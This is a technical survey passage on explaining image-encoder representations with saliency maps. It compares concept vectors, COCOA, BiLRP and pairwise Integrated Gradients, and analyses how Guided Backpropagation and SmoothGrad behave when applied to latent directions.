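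But detaching the norm changes the target. For two identical views, the plain gradient becomes $J^T h / \|h\|^2$, which is the self-weighted gradient of the unnormalised representation divided by a constant. The map is no longer blank, but it again shows what changes the representation's length, information the cosine was supposed to remove.

*HiLRP* also gives a reason to be wary of judging maps by eye. The paper tested an earlier LRP method on the class scores of five vision transformers, though the method did not fully cover their layers. The pixel scores added up to zero on four of the models and to 3.08 times the class score on the fifth. Yet the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 80% to 98% of images. The paper's new method is also far from exact conservation at the pixels, where its scores add up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score.

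Evidence on the label-free version is more limited. The paper uses 30 images to compare six differently trained versions of one transformer architecture, and concludes that the explanation depends on the training objective rather than the architecture. Because the architecture is the same in all six, the comparison can show that the objective matters, but not that it matters more than the architecture.

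### Directions from labelled examples

All of these targets describe an image in terms of itself. A user who wants to know why an encoder treats a face as smiling needs a direction in the latent space that corresponds to smiling. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, build one from examples. They take the mean representation of $n^+$ images with an attribute and subtract the mean representation of $n^-$ images without it:

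$$z_c = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{x \in X^+} f(x) - \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{x \in X^-} f(x).$$

Brocki and Chung take the gradient of $z_c^T f(x)$, which they call the concept score. This gradient is $J^T z_c$, so the concept vector $z_c$ takes the place of a class's weight vector. For the concept of smiling, the map marks the pixels that raise or lower the score. They developed the method for variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it, but the formula doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained.

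The attribute doesn't have to come from human labels. Brocki and Chung suggest using cluster membership as the concept. The common k-means algorithm assigns an image to the cluster with the nearest centre. For two centres $m_1$ and $m_2$, the difference in squared distance is

$$\|h - m_2\|^2 - \|h - m_1\|^2 = 2h^T(m_1 - m_2) + \|m_2\|^2 - \|m_1\|^2.$$

Only the first term depends on the image, so the difference between the cluster means is exactly the seed vector (up to a factor of 2) for explaining why the image is in cluster 1 rather than cluster 2. For this purpose, the concept direction is as well founded as a class score.

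The main weakness of using human attributes is that they can be correlated. Brocki and Chung cite earlier work which found that wearing lipstick is strongly correlated with wearing heavy makeup in photographs of faces. Suppose one latent dimension is 1 for faces with lipstick and another is 1 for faces with eye makeup, and both are 0 otherwise. If 90% of the faces with lipstick have eye makeup and 10% of the others do, the concept vector for lipstick is $(1, 0.8)$, so a map for "lipstick" would mark the eyes almost as strongly as the mouth.

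Multiplying $z_c$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, partly fixes this problem. The result is proportional to the weights of a linear classifier fitted by least squares. When half of the faces in the example have lipstick, this vector is $(4, 0)$, so the eyes no longer contribute. The corrected map also stays the same under any invertible change of latent coordinates, including a rescaling, while the map from $z_c$ alone stays the same only under rotations and reflections.

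This approach requires a reliable estimate of $\Sigma$, which has more than two million distinct entries for a representation with 2,048 dimensions. It also can't separate two attributes that always occur together. Even a good direction doesn't guarantee a good map. In one of Brocki and Chung's tests, the concept score separated images with a black square from images without one, but the gradient map did not highlight the square.

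With some encoders, the user can describe the direction in words. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a photograph and its caption have similar representations. The caption's representation can then serve as the seed vector. *HiLRP* does this using the cosine between the image and caption representations. A photograph of a koala has a cosine of 0.33 with the matching caption and 0.20 with "a photo of a car", and the paper reports more positive relevance on the animal for the matching caption. It presents these maps as illustrations and makes no claim about how well they locate objects.

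### A chosen group against a contrast group

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object to both RELAX and the self-weighted target because they compare an image only with itself. A pixel can score highly there because it keeps the representation away from regions that no real image reaches, which tells the user little. Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose a group of examples, the corpus $C$, and a contrast group, the foil $F$. The target is the average cosine similarity to the corpus minus the average cosine similarity to the foil:

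$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\cos\bigl(f(x), f(c)\bigr) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{r \in F}\cos\bigl(f(x), f(r)\bigr).$$

A user can now ask what makes this image similar to dogs as opposed to cats. Lin and colleagues show that the target equals $u(x)^T c$, where $c$ is the mean normalised representation of the corpus minus that of the foil. This is very close to Brocki and Chung's concept score, but COCOA normalises every representation first, so images with long representations don't dominate the averages and the length of $f(x)$ has no effect.

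The gradient of this target is

$$\nabla_x \gamma = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\, J^T\bigl(c - (u^T c)\,u\bigr).$$

The seed vector is the part of $c$ perpendicular to the image's own representation, so it vanishes only if $c$ lies along the line through $u$. This happens if the corpus contains only the image itself and there is no foil, which gives the blank map again. If the user then adds a foil, the plain gradient comes entirely from the foil, because the image's similarity to itself still contributes nothing.

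Lin and colleagues did not have this problem because they used methods such as Integrated Gradients, which evaluate the encoder at many inputs besides $x$. To test the maps, they restored the pixels of a blurred image in order of importance and recorded the probability a classifier assigned to the corpus's class. The area under this curve is the insertion score, and higher is better. For the deletion score, they blurred the most important pixels first, and lower is better.

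The table gives their results with Integrated Gradients for images of the same class as the corpus. The encoders are SimCLR for ImageNet, SimSiam (also trained without labels) for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a network trained with labels for MURA, a collection of X-rays. Each cell shows insertion, then deletion.

| Target | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.631 / 0.513 |
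| The same, minus a contrast group | 0.377 / 0.125 | 0.401 / 0.243 | 0.690 / 0.453 |
| Similarity to a chosen group | 0.377 / 0.147 | 0.355 / 0.249 | 0.653 / 0.500 |
| The same, minus a contrast group (COCOA) | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.807 / 0.330 |

On the X-rays, using a chosen group instead of the image itself raises the insertion score by 0.022, and subtracting a contrast group raises it by 0.059. Doing both raises it by 0.176, more than twice the sum of the two separate gains. On CIFAR-10, similarity to the image itself has the higher insertion score, though the confidence intervals overlap.

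The test favours COCOA in one respect, because it rewards maps that highlight evidence for the corpus's class, and only the last two targets in the table contain any information about that class. The results show that examples can steer a map towards a class of interest, but not that the self-weighted target fails to explain the representation as a whole.

COCOA needs few examples. Lin and colleagues used a corpus of 100 images, but found that a single image can be enough for good performance and that results were similar for any corpus of 20 or more. The number of foil images also made little difference. The choice of foil images does matter, because it changes $c$. A map made with cats as the foil explains a different target from one made with random photographs, so a published map should be accompanied by a description of its foil.

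### Scores for pairs of features

The last replacement for a class is a second input. If $a$ and $b$ are two images, their similarity $f(a)^T f(b)$ has the gradient $J_a^T f(b)$ with respect to $a$, so $f(b)$ is the seed vector. The resulting map shows which pixels of $a$ affect the similarity, but not which parts of $b$ they match. If both images contain a dog and a ball, a map that highlights both in $a$ doesn't show whether the encoder matched dog with dog or dog with ball.

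Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, therefore give a score to every pair of features, one from each input. For a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$ the formula follows from multiplying out the inner product:

$$f(a)^T f(b) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,(W^T W)_{ij}\, b_j.$$

Each term belongs to one feature of $a$ and one feature of $b$. The same decomposition holds for a ReLU network without biases if we replace the two copies of $W$ with the Jacobians at $a$ and $b$. The two-unit encoder is such a network. If we compare its input $(2, 1.5)$ with itself, the pair scores are

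$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -9 \\ -9 & 11.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair scores add up to 1.25, the squared length of the representation. Each row adds up to the score that Integrated Gradients gave that input for the self-weighted target, $-1$ for $x_1$ and $2.25$ for $x_2$. The score of $-1$ for $x_1$ is the sum of two larger effects that nearly cancel, 8 from $x_1$ on its own and $-9$ from its interaction with $x_2$. Each diagonal entry is the squared input times the squared length of its column in the Jacobian, so the pair scores contain the information in both the self-weighted map and the root-of-squares map.

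Eberle and colleagues consider this product of gradients too noisy for deep networks and use it only as a baseline. Their own method, BiLRP, replaces the gradients with LRP scores. It computes an LRP map of each latent dimension for both inputs, multiplies every score in one map by every score in the other, and adds the results over latent dimensions:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(a, b) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{LRP}(f_d, a) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_d, b).$$

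The pair scores add up to the similarity exactly if the network has no biases. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that their completeness property does not need this condition.

BiLRP takes $2D$ backward passes, or 4,096 for a representation with 2,048 dimensions. Eberle and colleagues shorten the computation by first projecting the representation to fewer dimensions. BiLRP also produces a score for every pair of input features, about 23 billion for two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so in practice the user has to group pixels into patches.

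Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients to pairs of sentences. A Siamese encoder is one network that processes two inputs separately so that software can compare the results. For each sentence they average the Jacobian along a line from a reference input $r$, here a sequence of padding symbols, to the sentence. With $\bar{J}_a$ and $\bar{J}_b$ for these averages, the pair scores are

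$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\,\bigl(\bar{J}_a^T \bar{J}_b\bigr)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j.$$

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that both this method and BiLRP multiply two matrices that resemble Jacobians. This method computes the matrices from interpolated inputs, while BiLRP uses LRP rules.

The scores add up to the similarity only if every sentence has zero similarity to the reference. Möller and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the reference's representation from all others. The reference itself then becomes the zero vector, which has no direction, so they also have to replace the cosine with the inner product and train the encoder further. They describe the loss in performance as modest. Their best adjusted encoder reaches a correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, against 87.6 for the standard version, but both figures use the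 cosine. With the inner product, which the pair scores decompose, the adjusted encoder reaches 82.6.

Their results give some reason for caution about reading only the brightest cells of such a table. The top 5% of word pairs account for 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation is 133 percentage points. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, they had to include at least 78% of all pairs.

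Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, from the same university, removed the need for further training. They keep the encoders as they are and accept that the pair scores add up to

$$s(a, b) - s(r_a, b) - s(a, r_b) + s(r_a, r_b),$$

where $s$ is the similarity. This is close to $s(a, b)$ if the references, such as a black image, have similarities near zero to everything. The method works for two images as well as for an image and a caption, and it was still in use in August 2026, when *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applied it to CLIP models.

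It also gives another way to avoid the blank map. If $a$ and $b$ are the same image and the encoder normalises its output, the expression becomes $2 - 2\cos(f(a), f(r))$, the squared distance between the normalised representations of the image and the reference. The pair scores then explain how the image differs from a black one, whether or not the black image has a similarity near zero.

### Was RELAX the first?

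In a December 2021 paper, Wickstrøm and colleagues call RELAX the first attribution-based approach to explaining representations. Their review of related work does not cite Brocki and Chung or Eberle and colleagues, though both groups had already computed pixel scores from a latent vector. Moeller and colleagues name two further works from 2020 on similarities in Siamese image encoders.

One could defend the claim by requiring that the method use no labels, since Wickstrøm and colleagues set aside some other approaches for using them. That would exclude a map for smiling, but not BiLRP or the version of Brocki and Chung's method that takes its concept from a cluster. BiLRP needs a second input, but the user can supply the same image twice and add up each row of the pair scores to get one map for one representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite both earlier works and, more fairly, describe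 the LRP methods as restricted to specific settings such as clustering and similarity. RELAX may still have been the first to explain a single representation by masking the input and comparing the result with the unmasked original, and it also estimates uncertainty for every pixel.

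## What does zeroing negative gradients do to the map of a representation?

The plain gradient of an encoder has the form $J^T v$, where the user chooses only the seed vector $v$. Guided Backpropagation zeroes negative gradients during the backward pass, so its maps no longer have this form. They look sharper than plain gradients, but that is a poor reason to trust them. For a representation, the zeroing means that combining latent dimensions before the backward pass can give a different map from combining their maps afterward. It may also remove most of the difference between the maps of different latent directions.

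### The rule at a ReLU

Take a single ReLU unit with input $y$, and let $r$ be the gradient that reaches its output from the layers above. The backward pass has to turn $r$ into a value for the unit's input. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, set out three ways of doing this. Writing $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise, they are

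$$\text{plain: } \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,r, \qquad \text{deconvnet: } \mathbb{1}[r>0]\,r, \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[r>0]\,r.$$

The deconvnet (deconvolutional network) is an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus for showing which part of an image activates a chosen neuron. The table shows each rule's result for the four combinations of signs.

| $y$ | $r$ | Plain | Deconvnet | Guided |
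|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the plain rule blocks gradients based on information from below the unit, the deconvnet uses information from above, and Guided Backpropagation uses both.

Springenberg and colleagues combined the deconvnet's rule, which zeroes negative gradients, with the rule from ordinary backpropagation, which zeroes gradients at inactive ReLUs, because their network had no max-pooling. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window. The deconvnet records where those values were, so its backward pass depends on the particular image. In their network, the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers. They argue that a neuron in a high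 layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it without information about the image. In Guided Backpropagation, the pattern of active ReLUs supplies this information.

"Striving for Simplicity", which introduced Guided Backpropagation, also blocks negative gradients because they belong to neurons that lower the activation being visualised. The paper acknowledges that the result is not a true gradient, and its evidence for the method is that the pictures look cleaner.

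The rationale for zeroing negative gradients doesn't account for double negatives. For example, let the target be $t = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$ at $x = 0.5$. Raising $x$ lowers the ReLU unit's output, which raises the target, so the plain gradient is $(-1)(-1) = 1$. Guided Backpropagation replaces the gradient of $-1$ at the unit's output with zero, which gives $x$ a score of zero. The map therefore omits features that raise the target by suppressing a unit that lowers it.

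### Clip first or average first?

Wickstrøm and colleagues adapt the method to representations by putting guided gradients into their earlier average (Equation 15 in the RELAX paper):

$$S_{GB} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla_{GB} f_d(x).$$

The shortcut of a single backward pass from the averaged seed no longer gives the same result. Let $G(v)$ be the guided map for the seed vector $v$. In the two-unit encoder used earlier, with input $(2, 1.5)$, the gradients reaching the two ReLUs are $v_1 - v_2$ and $-v_1 + 2v_2$. Both units are active, so

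$$G(v) = \bigl(\max(v_1 - v_2,\, 0),\; \max(2v_2 - v_1,\, 0)\bigr).$$

The first latent dimension has the guided map $(1, 0)$ and the second has $(0, 2)$. The average of these maps is $(0.5, 1)$. If we instead average the two dimensions first and run one backward pass from the seed $(0.5, 0.5)$, the map is $(0, 0.5)$.

Equation 15, read literally, removes the negative derivatives before averaging, so the first input scores 0.5. This prevents the cancellation that made the mean-gradient map miss this input. In the one-pass version, the derivatives of the two latent dimensions cancel before they reach the ReLU, so the input scores zero.

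For a ResNet-50, the literal version takes 2,048 backward passes per image. A programmer could easily run the one-pass version by accident, by replacing the average of the plain gradients with the gradient of the mean activation, which is exact for plain gradients, and then switching on the guided rule. The RELAX paper prints the equation and links to its code but doesn't describe how the maps were computed, so we can't tell from the paper which version produced the published scores. Computing time doesn't rule out the literal version, since 2,048 backward passes take a comparable amount of computation to the masking that RELAX itself needs for every map.

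The literal version still depends on the choice of axes. If we flip the sign of $h_2$, its guided map changes from $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 0)$, and the average becomes $(1, 0)$. The second input's score drops from the highest to zero, although every distance between representations is unchanged. A plain gradient would only change sign. In this encoder, adding the guided maps for $v$ and $-v$ gives the absolute values of the plain gradient, so averaging these sums over dimensions gives $(1, 1.5)$, the mean-absolute map from earlier. Deeper networks have no such simple identity.

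The self-weighted target of Crabbé and van der Schaar has a similar problem, because its justification assumes a linear importance method and Guided Backpropagation isn't linear. With the representation $(0.5, 1)$ as the seed, the guided map is $(0, 1.5)$, but weighting the two separate guided maps by the same numbers and adding them gives $(0.5, 2)$.

Encoders that end in ReLU units have a further problem, which affects every seed vector with negative entries. A ResNet-50 representation is an average of ReLU outputs over positions in the image, so the backward pass meets a ReLU straight away. The guided rule sets every negative entry of the seed to zero there, and hence

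$$G(v) = G\bigl(\max(v, 0)\bigr),$$

with the maximum taken entry by entry. If the seed is the mean of cluster 1 minus the mean of cluster 2, the guided map ignores every latent dimension that is higher in cluster 2. Pixels that keep the image out of cluster 2 by lowering those dimensions get no credit, so the map answers only part of the question. Concept vectors and class weights lose their negative entries in the same way.

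### Smiles, hats and coloured squares

Brocki and Chung applied guided gradients to directions in a latent space. They trained a variational autoencoder on CelebA, a set of 202,593 face photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". Its encoder reduces a 128-by-128-pixel image to 400 latent dimensions through five convolutional and two fully connected layers. The last layer has no ReLU, so at least the first step of the backward pass keeps the negative entries of a concept vector.

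For each attribute, they built a concept vector from 2,000 images and computed maps for images with high concept scores. They used Guided Backpropagation and a stricter variant, Rectified Gradient, which passes a gradient through a unit only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, Rectified Gradient is the same as Guided Backpropagation.

For "smiling", the guided map highlighted the mouth and chin, while the rectified map highlighted the teeth and cheeks. For "wearing hat", the maps highlighted the hat but also the teeth and parts of a racket. For eyeglasses, they highlighted the correct region of the face but left the glasses themselves dark. Brocki and Chung concluded that the maps tend to miss dark features and overstate bright ones.

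To test this, they inserted blue squares into 10,000 pictures and retrained the autoencoder with those pictures included. They also ran the experiment with black squares. For each colour, they computed the concept scores of 20,000 images, half of them with a square. The scores separated images with a square from those without one well for both colours, so the encoder had detected both kinds of square. The map showed the blue square clearly but only partly marked the edges of the black one.

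This experiment is useful because the right answer is known in advance. The concept score responds to the black square but the map doesn't highlight it, so the gradient calculation is at fault, as Brocki and Chung say. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guided rule, since they don't show plain gradient maps for the same images.

The maps of facial attributes are weaker evidence. Brocki and Chung show each attribute on an image chosen for its high score on that attribute, so both the image and the seed vector change from one map to the next. A map that marks the mouth of a smiling face might also have marked it for "wearing hat". Testing this would require maps for both concepts on the same face.

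Their second application has a similar gap. They trained another autoencoder on gene activity measured at 267 spots in a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb, treating each gene's measurements as a small image. They derived a concept vector for each of three tissue layers from the 50 genes most strongly correlated with a known marker gene for that layer. The maps of three other genes highlighted the expected layers, but if a gene is active mainly in one layer, a map that just copied its image would highlight that layer too.

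### A partial copy of the image

Nie and colleagues argue that copying is largely what Guided Backpropagation does. They start with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the outputs, and all its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Let $y_j$ be the patch of the image at position $j$, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $V_{ijk}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at position $j$ to output $k$. The guided map of output $k$ adds up the following contribution from every patch position:

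$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ijk}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i^T y_j > 0].$$

With many filters, the sum comes close to $N$ times its expected value. The output weight and the filter are independent, so the expectation is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbb{1}[w^T y_j > 0]\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}.$$

The second factor points along the patch because the forward ReLU keeps only filters that have a positive dot product with the patch. The components of these filters perpendicular to the patch cancel, which leaves a copy of the patch scaled to a fixed length. The first factor is positive because the guided rule has removed all negative output weights. Putting the patches back in their places gives a map that resembles the image and no longer depends on the output $k$.

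For the plain gradient, the first factor is $\mathbb{E}[V] = 0$, so the copies cancel and only noise remains. This noise is correct because the outputs of a random network depend randomly on the pixels.

The number of filters needed depends on the patch size. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most around a thousand. A network without small local filters has to recover the whole image at once, which is much harder. In their experiments on random networks, a fully connected layer with 4,096 units gave only noise. On a smaller image, even 70,000 such units didn't match a convolutional layer with 64 filters. The sharpness of guided maps therefore comes partly from the convolutional architecture, whatever the network has learned.

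The calculation assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to trained ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that trained filters block some patches, such as those without edges, and that the guided map reassembles the rest. The map would then be a partial copy of the image. Training would affect which patches appear, but the choice of output would have little effect.

They tested the claim on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the guided map.

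The distances show that guided maps depend little on the class. They are weaker evidence in favour of the plain gradient, because a map can depend strongly on the output and still fail to mark the right pixels. Two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart, and the plain gradient had the larger distance even in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the classes have no meaning.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the result to a family of rules that remove negative terms during the backward pass. For a network with one hidden layer, it assumes only that the random weights have mean zero and favour no direction. It measures alignment by the cosine between the map and the input. In the two-unit encoder, the cosine with the input $(2, 1.5)$ is 0.6 for the mean-gradient map $(0, 0.5)$ and 0.89 for the literal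 guided average $(0.5, 1)$. Removing negative gradients at active units tends to raise the cosine because those terms pull the map away from the activations.

Image recovery would also explain the missing black square. If black pixels have the value zero, a copy of the image leaves them at zero, while a blue pixel keeps a positive value in its blue channel. The bright teeth in the map for "wearing hat" fit the same explanation. Brocki and Chung cite Nie and colleagues, but believe that the threshold in Rectified Gradient prevents image recovery. Zheng and colleagues disagree and include Rectified Gradient among the rules that align with the input. They also describe a final step in which the method multiplies the map by the input, which would set every zero-valued pixel to zero regardless of its gradient.

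Nie and colleagues consider a guided map in principle unrelated to the network's decision, whereas Zheng and colleagues regard it as the input information that the network uses to decide. Under the second view, the map could still be of some use for a representation, because seeing which patches pass through the convolutional layers could help show what reaches the representation. But this is much less than explaining a particular latent direction, and a random network also gives a recognisable map.

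### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed eight methods that modify the backward pass, including Guided Backpropagation. They found that all except DeepLIFT gave explanations that didn't depend on the parameters of later layers. In an encoder, those layers determine how one latent dimension differs from another.

Their main theorem concerns rules that multiply the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer, as some versions of LRP do. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector. Three multiplications by a small matrix already show the effect:

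$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The seeds $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but the products map them to $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.997. Once we rescale the maps for display, the two seeds give almost the same picture.

The rank-one theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation keeps the negative entries in its weight matrices, and its clipping makes the backward pass nonlinear, so no fixed matrix product describes that pass for all seeds. Sixt and colleagues say that it fails in a different way and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

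A rough calculation shows why clipping could still make the maps converge. Take two long seed vectors whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. They are nearly perpendicular. After we set the negative entries of both to zero, the cosine between them is about $1/\pi \approx 0.32$, because both now point towards the all-positive corner of the space. If random weights follow, they roughly preserve this cosine and the next clip raises it again. For a cosine of $\rho$ before the clip, the cosine afterwards is

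$$\kappa(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos \rho)}{\pi}.$$

Starting from zero, the cosine rises to 0.32 after one clip, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. In the same model, the cosine for the plain gradient stays near zero throughout. The model leaves out the link between a layer's weights and which of its units are active. Judging by Nie and colleagues' argument, this link probably makes guided maps even more alike, because it adds a component along the layer's input to all of them. Trained weights and skip connections, which carry a signal around a group of layers, could change these numbers considerably.

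### Can guided maps tell latent directions apart?

If guided maps hardly depend on the seed vector, choosing a seed carefully achieves little. The maps for "smiling" and "wearing hat" would look much the same on a given face, and so would those for latent dimensions 17 and 18. Equation 15 would then average 2,048 similar maps. The order of averaging and clipping would also matter little once we rescaled the maps, because both versions would show the same filtered image. The order has a large effect only if the guided maps of different latent dimensions differ, as they do in the two-unit encoder.

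Several measurements are relevant, but all come from classifiers trained with labels. Nie and colleagues measured distances between class maps, which are also distances between maps of latent directions because each class weight vector is a seed for the encoder inside the classifier. Their argument about individual latent dimensions is only indirect. They compared the weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found similar histograms, and inferred that any two neurons in this layer have almost the same guided map. But two sets of weights can have identical histograms and be perpendicular, so the inference also needs the averaging argument from the random network. Computing the maps and comparing them would be more convincing.

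Sixt and colleagues come closer to a general test. They replace the backward signal at a chosen layer with random vectors (random seed vectors, in the terms used here), continue the backward pass, and use the cosine to measure how far the results converge. They report convergence on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for every modified method they analysed except DeepLIFT. The SimCLR and SwAV encoders in the RELAX experiments also use the ResNet-50 architecture, so a similar result is likely for them, although their weights are different.

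None of these works measures whether guided maps separate latent directions in an encoder trained without labels. Wickstrøm and colleagues show only maps averaged over all latent dimensions, and Brocki and Chung don't compare different concepts on the same image. A simple test would compute guided maps for many pairs of seed vectors on each image, record the cosine similarity between the two maps in each pair, and do the same with plain gradients. Inserting coloured squares would make the test stronger. With a blue square on one side of a face and a green one on the other, the map for each colour should highlight only its own square.

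Until someone does this, it seems safer to read a guided map of a representation as a filtered picture of the input. The method also performs poorly in tests that randomise a classifier's weights, as Sriram and Conati (2023) recount in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backward rules among the hidden choices that authors should report, with Guided Backpropagation as its example. For a representation, they should also report the seed vector and whether they clipped before or after averaging.

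### Networks without ReLU units

Most vision transformers use a smooth function called GELU in place of the ReLU. GELU multiplies its input $y$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $y$. The guided rule has no unique counterpart for this function. The derivative of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so we can remove negative gradients before or after multiplying by it and get the same result. The derivative of GELU is negative for inputs below about $-0.75$, where the order changes the result.

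For example, at $y = -1$ the derivative is about $-0.083$. If a gradient of 3 arrives from above, the unit passes down $-0.25$ if we clip before multiplying by the derivative, and zero if we clip afterwards. For an incoming gradient of $-3$, the results are zero and $0.25$. Neither order is obviously correct, and clipping first can still let negative gradients leave the unit.

Clipping at the GELU units would also leave much of a transformer's gradient unchanged. These units usually sit on a side branch of each block, and a skip connection bypasses them. If a block computes $h + g(h)$, its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $g$, so a negative gradient can pass through the skip connection unclipped. It can also pass through the attention layers, which mix information between different parts of the image. In a standard ResNet-50, by contrast, a ReLU follows each addition,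 so clipping there affects both paths.

Captum, a widely used explanation library for PyTorch, implements Guided Backpropagation by changing the backward pass of a network's ReLU modules. If a transformer has no such modules, the function returns the plain gradient instead of a guided map. Captum also misses any ReLU that the network's code calls as a function instead of defining as a module, so even a convolutional network can produce a partly guided map or a plain one. If the map is identical to the plain gradient for the same seed vector, the guided rule had no effect.

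## What does averaging over noisy inputs do to the map of a representation?

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. It does not change the backward pass, so for a fixed seed vector $v$ the result is still $J^T v$, with the Jacobian $J$ averaged over the noise. Different seed vectors can therefore still give different maps, which is doubtful for Guided Backpropagation. But noise causes problems for some of the targets used for representations. With a cosine target, for example, the averaged map can be mostly sampling error.

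### Adding noise and averaging

For a target $t$ and $K$ noisy copies of the input, the smoothed map is

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla t(x + \xi_k), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each $\xi_k$ adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues state the noise level as a percentage of the range between the image's smallest and largest pixel values. Judging by eye, they found that 10% to 20% noise gave the best-looking maps on ImageNet photographs, although the ideal level varied from image to image, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

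Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient at a single point is partly an accident. They took a photograph and a copy with noise too faint for people to notice, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the line between the two images. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. They therefore conjecture that a local average is more meaningful than the value at one point, but allow that the maps may improve for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

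Wickstrøm and colleagues apply the method to representations by smoothing their mean-gradient map (Equation 16 in the RELAX paper):

$$S_{SG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f_d(x + \xi_k).$$

### The gradient of a blurred encoder

Let $t_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[t(x + \xi)]$ be the average value of the target over the noise. This is a Gaussian blur of the function $t$, not of the picture. It averages over images with slightly different pixel values and does not mix neighbouring pixels. For the functions that ReLU networks compute, we can swap the average and the derivative:

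$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla t(x + \xi)] = \nabla t_\sigma(x).$$

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the blurred target rather than the original target. If the target is $v^T f$ with $v$ fixed, it estimates the gradient of $v^T f_\sigma$, where $f_\sigma$ is the blurred encoder.

For example, the gradient of a single unit, $\max(x - 1, 0)$, is 0 below $x = 1$ and 1 above. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 blurs this step into a smooth curve, $\Phi((x-1)/0.2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ lands above 1. At $x = 0.9$, averaging raises the gradient from 0 to 0.31, and at $x = 1.1$ it lowers the gradient from 1 to 0.69.

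The plain gradient of 0 is correct for the encoder at $x = 0.9$, because the unit does not respond to a tiny change there. The smoothed gradient of 0.31 also reflects that a slightly larger change would switch the unit on. Which value is better depends on the question. With 50 noisy copies, the smoothed estimate has a standard error of about 0.07.

For this one unit, averaging over noise replaces a hard switch with a soft one, which we could compute from the formula without drawing any noise. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) applies a related idea to whole networks, using a formula to soften the hard switches and avoid repeated noisy evaluations. In a deep network, softening the switches differs from averaging over noisy inputs, because noise in the pixels reaches many units at once and moves them together. The paper also combines the two approaches.

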